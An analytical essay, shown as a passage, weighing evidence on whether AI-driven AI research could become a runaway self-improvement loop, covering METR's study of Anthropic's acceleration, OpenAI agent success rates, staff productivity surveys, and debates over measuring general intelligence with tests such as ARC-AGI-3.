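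Eth and Davidson expect people to concentrate on whatever tasks AI can't yet do, which would raise these ceilings somewhat. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will soon progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research similarly rewards enormous persistence in collecting easy gains. The comparison is weakest on checking results, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, but to find out whether a training method works, someone usually has to train a model with it.

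The difficulty of checking answers also limits the data that models can learn from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from July 2026, describes how AI can write its own mathematics problems, keep the ones with verified answers and train on them. Many other kinds of work have no comparable way to verify answers. People who expect an explosion reply that automated researchers would first develop a learning method as efficient as a human's, and would then need little outside data. Without such a method, software research could speed up enormously while the resulting systems improved much more slowly outside AI research, coding and mathematics. They would be superhuman in those fields but not superintelligent.

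Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is already improving AI and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but doesn't think it will lead to a fast takeoff. Many sceptics similarly accept that this feedback loop exists but doubt that it is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

### How strong the loop is now

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself without people eventually, but thinks a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough. If his "strength" is comparable to r, his estimate implies an r of 0.1 to 0.2, below Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2.

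The disagreement is mostly about λ, which measures how much faster research goes when more AI works on it. Naam's October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, emphasises internal data from OpenAI, where token use per researcher had risen 124-fold while experiments per researcher had risen only 1.6-fold. If experiments stand for progress and tokens for research effort, λ is log(1.6) / log(124), or about 0.1. Eth and Davidson's example with papers assumes a λ of 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4.

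With a thousand times as much AI labour, research would go about twice as fast if λ is 0.1, a thousand times as fast if it is 1, and more than ten thousand times as fast if it is 1.4.

Changing λ alone can turn an optimistic estimate into one like Naam's. If r is 1.4, as in computer vision, and λ is 1, then β is about 0.7. With the same β and a λ of 0.1, r is only 0.14, which makes the loop about seven times too weak to run away. This assumes that the human researchers in the original data had a λ of 1. If theirs was 0.5, then β is about 0.36, and the AI loop is less than four times too weak. Past growth rates give only the ratio of λ to β, so they can't determine the researchers' λ.

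But the OpenAI comparison is a poor measure of λ. Tokens are cheap, and people may use many of them on work that has little to do with experiments. Counting experiments also doesn't measure their quality. Most importantly, people still direct the work. If the number of experiments rose so little because people had no time to plan and check more of them, full automation would remove that limit. But if the company ran out of computers, more AI researchers would help about as little as Naam expects.

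Naam also cites experiments in which many agents work on a problem together. He finds that larger teams solve many problems faster, but their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and sometimes stop. In the clearest results with larger teams, each tenfold increase in agents improves performance by at most a fixed amount, which is too little to sustain the loop. About 10,000 agents worked at once on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem that Patel mentions, but Naam points out that this number doesn't show how much the additional agents contributed.

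These results mainly apply to adding copies of the same model. Better software can also make each copy faster or more intelligent, and one researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't duplicate work as two researchers might. Naam's evidence is therefore strong against the idea that more copies alone would produce a runaway gain, but weaker against a loop in which each generation is also more capable than the last.

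A measured speed-up at an AI company would not settle the dispute either. METR guesses that AI has caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but sceptics cited in *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, research could become several times faster once and then slow down again, as in the example with an r of 0.7. A direct test would have AI systems do research without human help on a fixed number of computers, vary the number of AI systems and how fast they think, and measure how much the software improves.

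## What has been measured inside AI companies

No company has published a test of that kind. Companies do have internal records of how fast their models improve, how much their staff think they gain from AI, and how often agents finish the work that researchers give them. One of these measures can rise without the others. Agents could complete many tasks without making research much faster, and even if AI did make research much faster, people might still direct all of it.

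### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside look at the question. METR's researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to the extracts Mowshowitz quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 employees.

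Researchers concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A narrower result is that the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made roughly two years of progress, at its old rate, in one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the unreleased models behind part of this result finished training between July and October.

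METR thinks AI caused most of the current acceleration, about 80% according to Infobae, though the estimate is very uncertain. It applies only to October 2026, because METR believes other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If we simply split the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's old pace in that proportion, AI accounts for about 0.7 of it, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

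AI did this mostly by assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarizes METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that the old rate may have been unusually low. For example, if Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter higher than the one METR recorded, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

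The redactions are a bigger problem for outside readers. McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's cuts to the roughly 100-page report make the work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Mowshowitz points out that the cuts include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it says it is not confident.

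Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, whereas a company trying to promote its shares would more likely have overstated it. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

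### How much more people get done

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's new code, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code, not its quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by June 2026.

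Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research as a whole. Coding is only part of the job, so output doesn't have to rise eightfold. But if each new line is as good and as concise as the old ones, he argues, all the standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. A common formula of this type is

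output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1−a)

where a is the weight of coding. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^a, which is 2 for a weight of one third and 2.8 for a weight of one half. The result is sensitive to the assumption about lines. If Claude needs twice as many lines as a person for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and with a weight of one third output rises only 1.6 times. Kwa says that the conclusion is his own and that others at METR disagree with it.

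People's estimates of their own gains vary even more. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, users of the best internal model were reporting a gain of around 12 times in informal Slack polls, about twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People answer them with little thought, and when individual employees work faster, the company as a whole doesn't speed up by the same amount.

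A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be right, though. Suppose half the time a company's work used to take was spent on tasks that now go 12 times as fast, and the other half on things that go no faster, such as waiting for training runs. The company's work as a whole would then go 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8, times as fast.

METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of survey in its review of Anthropic's risk report from February. It objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey, and said the results were little evidence about the level of risk. METR's own survey (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent estimated that they worked three times as fast with AI, but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because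 they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer with a boast. The median answers were 40% of their team's people or, separately, 30% of its computing power. If a team would only just accept the first trade, it values 60% of its people with agents as much as all of them without, which means agents multiply its labour by about 1.7. By the same reasoning, the second trade values agents as much as a 1.4-fold increase in computing power. These are guesses about an imaginary trade, but they are much closer to METR's survey than to the twelvefold claims on Slack.

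### Running experiments and choosing them

AI is clearly better than people at some parts of research. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But the goal and the score are fixed in advance, so a model can keep trying changes and timing the result.

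Another Anthropic experiment left more to the agents, which designed every test themselves. The agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A feedback loop needs that transfer, because small-scale discoveries speed up AI development only if they also work on the models a company builds.

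To test judgement, Anthropic took real sessions in which a researcher and Claude had investigated an open-ended problem, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed a model only the work up to that point and asked it for a next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the model's step better than the researcher's 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

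Those percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the person had gone wrong in every case. Even a mediocre adviser might often have done better, and nobody tested how often Claude would have gone wrong where the person did well. The judge was also a Claude model, which may be biased towards the kind of suggestion that Claude makes. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more useful, because both models were tested on the same cases.

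OpenAI's researchers still credit themselves with most of the ideas behind their models. The company asked researchers who had worked on two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, where the main ideas had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers named only ideas that came from people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. These same researchers rate the agents highly, which makes it less likely that they simply remembered their own contributions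 best. In another poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

Anthropic's next-step test and OpenAI's interviews may measure different things. Suggesting the next step in an investigation is easier to practise and score than deciding which problem is worth a year of work. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead over AI in ideas for long.

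### Work that agents finish alone

OpenAI has published the best data on how agents perform on ordinary research work. In September, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. But high-level planning made up a tiny part of what they wrote, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

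In November, OpenAI reported how often agents succeed with no help at all. Their 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours was double the rate in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, it had risen from 13% to 35%. The kind of work made a large difference:

| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
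| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that work an agent reports as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* converts these results, and a similar chart from Google, into time horizons. He found that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR-style horizons estimated from the models' ECI scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long.

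Naam also argues that real-work horizons are growing much more slowly than benchmark horizons. OpenAI's two success rates for each month allow a rough check. If the two groups of tasks typically take three hours and six hours, METR's S-shaped curve gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is one doubling every five months, not much slower than on benchmarks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. The calculation is crude because it uses results on tasks of several hours to estimate performance on tasks of a few minutes, but the October figure is close to Naam's. These estimates support his claim at 80% success but mostly contradict it at 50%.

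Agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail a fair number of short ones, possibly because their success rates vary widely across kinds of work. An agent that can't handle the code for running models will probably fail even a short task involving that code, however well it monitors training. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures understate agents' improvement if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid the kinds that fail.

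### Why benchmark horizons are so much longer

Much of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR times people who are new to the project, whereas a maintainer would already know the code, according to AI Engineer, a software conference's website. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the exact field might be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes METR's newcomer five hours could then take an OpenAI researcher 30 minutes, and an agent that completes it would get a horizon ten times as long from METR as from OpenAI. This could explain a tenfold gap, leaving a factor of 3.3 unexplained for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google.

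Benchmark tasks are also much more clearly specified than researchers' requests, which may leave out something the agent needs to know. An employee would ask for the missing information. OpenAI's November figures include only what agents do without help, so a task that needs one short answer from the researcher presumably counts as a failure, even if the agent saves hours of work.

These problems are worse at the 80% threshold. Even on METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. If a fifth of real requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, an agent can't reach 80% success even on the shortest tasks, so its 80% horizon is zero however capable the model is.

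Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that a nine-hour benchmark horizon does not equal nine hours of a researcher's job. It is weaker evidence of how far away full automation is. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed the same size and horizons doubled every four months, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam's case depends on the gap continuing to widen, as it has at 80% success.

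### What made Anthropic faster

Naam believes that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. A company that is behind can copy methods that have worked elsewhere, so it can advance faster than the leaders for a while, but this should stop once it is in front. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch AI's data, and METR's estimate of the acceleration went up when METR added models that finished training as late as October. Catching up probably helped in late 2025, but it is a poor explanation for the most recent progress.

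Higher spending, which Imas and Garicano emphasise, is harder to rule out, though Naam notes that their analysis leaves open how much of the acceleration came from AI. Spending was already rising rapidly under the old trend, so it could explain the acceleration only if inputs started to grow faster. METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. But companies also need staff, data and computing power for experiments, which METR's statement doesn't cover.

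Evidence from other companies is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI was the main cause. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, yet its internal index has risen at only 1.2 times Epoch AI's rate for the industry since August 2025. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), states that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and that people remain involved even though AI is automating some components. If AI assistance nearly doubles the pace of progress, it is strange that only one of three companies with similar tools has reported such a speedup.

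Different baselines may explain part of the difference. METR compares Anthropic with its own record since March 2024, six months before the first public reasoning models, when the whole industry was improving much more slowly. Epoch AI calculates its rate from late 2024 onwards, so that rate already includes the faster progress that came with reasoning. OpenAI might also show a large acceleration against a baseline like Anthropic's, and Anthropic's acceleration would probably be smaller against a later one. OpenAI's figure also covers many months in which agents did little. At the start of 2026, its median researcher used them only modestly.

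The public evidence suggests that AI has made a real contribution at Anthropic, but it doesn't establish precisely how large. The acceleration continued as the tools improved, which fits this conclusion, and METR saw far more evidence than it could publish. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, and with a less favourable baseline, AI's contribution could be well below a doubling.

### From delegated tasks to a runaway loop

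The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in September 2026 that delegating tasks to AI is several steps short of an intelligence explosion. At least three other conditions would have to hold. Delegating a task saves time only if checking the AI's work is quicker than doing the task. The saved time speeds up a company only if the company was short of staff time rather than computing power. Faster research keeps accelerating only if r, the returns to research, is above 1.

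Some evidence suggests that computing power is already the scarcer resource. In August, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run Astra models, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in a week. Increased work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. OpenAI also reports that each active experimenter runs more experiments than ever, but adds that its supply of computing power has grown a lot over the same period.

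Anthropic responds to arguments like Narayanan's by saying that partial automation already compounds. It says most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while brilliant new ideas come years apart. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them and steer far more research than before. Anthropic estimates that choosing directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 9% and everything else became instant, research could go about 11 times as fast.

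That would be an enormous change, but the work that still needs people would limit it, so progress would not accelerate indefinitely. Anthropic's less cautious argument is that AI will acquire judgement as it acquired other skills, such as explaining jokes. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview on the next-step test gives this some support. If the argument is right, the share of work that needs people will keep shrinking and the limit will keep rising.

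The speed-up at Anthropic also gives a rough estimate of the loop's strength, but the estimate depends on which productivity figure one believes. In the feedback equation, the exponent λ relates research labour to the speed of progress. If AI multiplied Anthropic's research labour by 12 and progress went 1.9 times as fast, λ is log(1.9) / log(12), or about 0.26. If labour only doubled, λ is 0.93. With a β of 0.7, as in the earlier example based on computer vision, r is 0.37 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. The highest productivity figures reported by Anthropic's staff, taken literally, therefore imply a loop far too weak to sustain itself, because a huge increase in labour produced only a modest increase in speed. The more cautious estimates leave more room for a runaway loop.

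Neither value is very reliable. The calculation assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up, and it compares a productivity figure from October with progress over a full year, even though the tools were worse for most of that year. Models that finish training in October also reflect research done months earlier, so some of the effect of the newest tools has yet to appear in any index.

A single estimate of the speed-up isn't enough to tell whether a loop is gaining strength. If AI has doubled the pace of research just once, Anthropic's index will continue along a line about twice as steep as before. If the loop is strengthening, the line will steepen again as better models take over more of the work. The rise from Anthropic's own estimate of 1.7 to METR's 1.9 would fit a strengthening loop, but both figures are well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

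## How close current systems are to general human ability

For a self-improvement loop to keep gaining strength, AI would have to take over the parts of research that people still do. Sceptics doubt that current systems are close to this. Their doubts mostly concern abilities that nearly every adult has, such as remembering last week's work, rather than the expert skills that AI companies advertise. Two recent tests try to measure how general the systems are, and they give very different impressions.

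### Ten abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems from 0% to 100% against the standard of a well-educated adult. The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups using a century of test results. It covers ten abilities, each worth 10% and divided into narrower ones. Many of the tasks are simple, such as a common-sense question about whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

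| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

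Different forms of memory accounted for 22 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. It could not store anything new for the long term, and it was no better than GPT-4 at recalling its knowledge fluently and without making things up. Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists only these two models, so there is no official score for 2026 systems. The score leaves out physical skills and specialised job knowledge, and it doesn't directly predict how much work AI can automate.

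Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on long-term storage would still get nine points for its speed, but he doubts that a system that cannot retain new information is generally intelligent.

The overall score depends heavily on how the ten results are averaged. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root, gives GPT-5 a score of zero because one of the results is zero. If its long-term memory score rose from zero to one out of ten, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 58%, while the geometric mean would rise from zero to 49%. Which average is closer to the truth depends on how much the other nine abilities need memory to be useful, which is the question behind the missing-ingredient argument.

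### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC Prize, a foundation that develops AI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into small turn-based games without instructions. The system has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve all the games. To set a standard for efficiency, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

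When the test came out, its creator, François Chollet, said the best models scored below 1% and that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came within months. Most of the scores below are from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the GPT-5.5 score is from its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

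| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 100% |

Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses, the software around a model that determines, among other things, what the model can remember between steps. ARC Prize's standard harness kept only the notes Astra chose to write, while OpenAI's also kept its hidden reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely reported rise from 7.8% to 99.9% mixed the two harnesses, and that the fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%. Better settings would have helped the older models too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims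 GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI said that Sol could beat Opus 5 with two different settings, and Chollet in effect conceded that the original test had put Sol at a disadvantage. Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

Much of the leap came from letting models keep more of their earlier thinking. This is close to a direct test of the missing-ingredient argument, and performance improved a lot, though the memory only had to last for one game.

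*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the ARC Prize foundation, calls the model a "step-function change" in capability. It also notes that leading models tend either to miss a game's rules or to work them out and then play about as efficiently as people do. A score based on such results will rise sharply once models start to work out the rules, even if the underlying improvement is more gradual. Astra also did no better than the model it replaced on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which covers many kinds of task, with both scoring 61.

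ARC Prize does not consider Astra an AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the test's games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life. The pseudonymous essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* went further, saying that no score on such a test, even 100%, would show that a system is AGI. It also cited the GPT models' nearly flat results on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, as evidence of how little they had progressed. GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, which must be at least weak evidence of general ability if low scores are evidence against it.

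### No lasting memory

The most serious gap is that current models don't accumulate knowledge from experience as a person does, which Bostrom compared to a permanent first day on the job. Reynolds says current models imitate lasting memory with external retrieval and very long context windows (the text a model can take in at once). These help in the way notes do, but a person who has done a job for a year knows much more than they wrote down.

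Dwarkesh Patel calls the lack of continual learning a "huge bottleneck" to the usefulness of models. He also thinks solving it could set off an intelligence explosion with no further progress in algorithms, because copies of one model working throughout the economy could pool everything they learned. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that models stuck at their present level would still transform the economy, since people would build their work around what the models can do. He may well be right about their usefulness, but a system that people have to build around cannot yet do the full range of what a person does.

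A more direct reply is that companies could retrain a model on its own recent work every week, and later every day. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this would be enough. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he says that training a model on text it has just produced doesn't make it smarter and only narrows the range of what it writes. The model would first need some way to work out which of its thoughts were true. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, but it is much less clear who or what would check the model's conclusions after a difficult week with a client. No result from 2026 has closed this gap. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are not much evidence of progress on it, because models didn't have to remember what they learned in one game a month later.

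### Learning from few examples

Children learn a new concept from a handful of examples, whereas language models need vast amounts of text. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who believe that AGI has arrived, argue that learning slowly does not make a system less intelligent, just as a chess master who needed ten years is as good as one who reached the same level in one. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes this argument, and in the comments Elisa Freschi objects that the disparity is too large for such a comparison. To her, it suggests that a baby recognises a pattern while a model relies on the sheer amount of data.

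Nobody disputes that training a model is extremely inefficient by human standards, but a trained model can be efficient at picking up something new. In its more favourable harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize had also relaxed its standard, which was originally the second-best human player, because that player was sometimes just lucky. But the choice of baseline doesn't explain Astra's result, because Astra needed about half as many actions as a typical person.

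Astra needed little experience with the games, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817, while the human players received about $13 for each game they attempted. The games are also tiny, and nobody has shown that a model can learn a whole new profession from as little experience as an apprentice gets.

### Uneven ability

Hendrycks and colleagues described the abilities of then-current models as "jagged", and later models are still uneven. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, but that it did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Current models can write software, pass medical exams and learn new games, so El Louadi's claim in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that they "remain narrow" is hard to defend, though they certainly have odd gaps in their abilities.

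Chen and his colleagues point out that people have gaps in their abilities too, since no individual can do everything. A commenter on Daily Nous made what seems to me the stronger part of the opposing argument. The commenter said that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which questions they are likely to get wrong, and would probably be right, whereas a language model's mistakes are unpredictable.

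An employer can plan around an AI system's weaknesses if they are predictable, but if the system might fail at any task, someone has to check all its work. Unpredictable failures matter most in jobs where checking is slow.

### Work that nobody can easily check

Sceptics also doubt that skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work. The recent speed-up was clearest in programming and mathematics, and METR's staff did not find any of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan argues that agents, such as one that books travel, often have to learn to handle unusual cases in real use. This limits the speed of progress, because developers have to wait for failures to happen and customers may not want to be test subjects.

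The best reply is that models have improved at such work anyway, and OpenAI's agents now finish far more real research tasks without help than they did in March. Astra scored about 80 points higher than its predecessor on a test of long office-type projects, but about 80 points lower on a test that weights tasks by their economic value. Some skill evidently carries over, but these results give no reason to assume that a large gain in mathematics brings an equal gain in running a project.

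### The physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that systems trained mainly on text lack a model of the physical world, so they can't foresee the results of their actions as a person or even a cat can. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026) summarizes interviews with LeCun, Hassabis and others from January 2026, and lists world models among the abilities current systems lack, along with continual learning, long-range planning and robustness.

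Chen and his colleagues reply with a low standard, under which a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Another commenter on Daily Nous, Ali Hasan, objects that they ignore John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and gives perfect answers in Chinese. But correct predictions matter more than understanding for judging what AI can do.

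ARC-AGI-3 offers some evidence about prediction. In the spring, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of games and named one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model". By September, Astra was writing down a game's rules in its own compact notation. When it could also run code, it wrote programs that planned a route through one maze game, predicted the movements of patrols and compared those predictions with what happened. This is a world model by most definitions, but only of a small grid with fixed rules. LeCun's objection is about kitchens and traffic, which the test doesn't cover.

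How much motor skills matter depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude them from theirs, and a system could meet Good's standard for superintelligence even if it couldn't do physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

### Whether there is a ladder to climb

Psychology gives some support to Riemer and Peter's objection that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without drawing on research into human intelligence tests, which does define it. In people, the idea rests on the finding that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but had no long-term memory storage, a combination that hardly occurs in healthy adults. A test may therefore reveal much less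 about a model's general ability than about a person's.

This is a good reason to distrust any single number, including the 57%. The question is still meaningful, because each ability can be tested separately. A system that matched an educated adult on all ten would be general in the ordinary sense, whether or not the abilities rise together in machines.

### The case that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that AI already has human-level intelligence (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, commentary in *Nature*, 2026). They say that people routinely ask more of machines than of one another. We don't expect a person to be infallible or to master every field, and we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without examining how their brains work.

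In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego thought that leading models had met the first two of three tiers of evidence, and that this was enough to show general human ability. Erika Johnson of the university describes the lowest tier as adequate conversation and basic literacy. In a 2025 study at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Johnson says the expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which hardly any person achieves.

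Philosophers found several weak points in the article. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that it treats "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same. Daniel Story noticed that the article starts from a definition based on what humans can do but later dismisses the demand for physical skills as biased towards humans. Tim Maudlin raised an old counterexample to any purely behavioural test, a gigantic look-up table that contains a good answer to every possible question but is not intelligent. He thinks we can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same behaviour in a person and a computer, because we know different things about how each came to produce it.

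Will Conner argued that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues accept that current models rarely start anything without a prompt, but compare them with the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer when someone asked. A system that acts only when prompted could be intelligent, but it would be of limited use for research that nobody is directing.

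Chen's assessment differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues because the two measure different things. Chen's tiers rank systems by the difficulty of the problems they can solve. Hendrycks's framework measures breadth across ten abilities and gives no extra credit for performance above the level of an educated adult. The same system can therefore be near the top of Chen's scale and barely past halfway on Hendrycks's. The working definition of AGI, a system that can do the full range of what a capable person can do, is closer to Hendrycks's, and by that standard a system that can't retain what it learned last month is not yet AGI.

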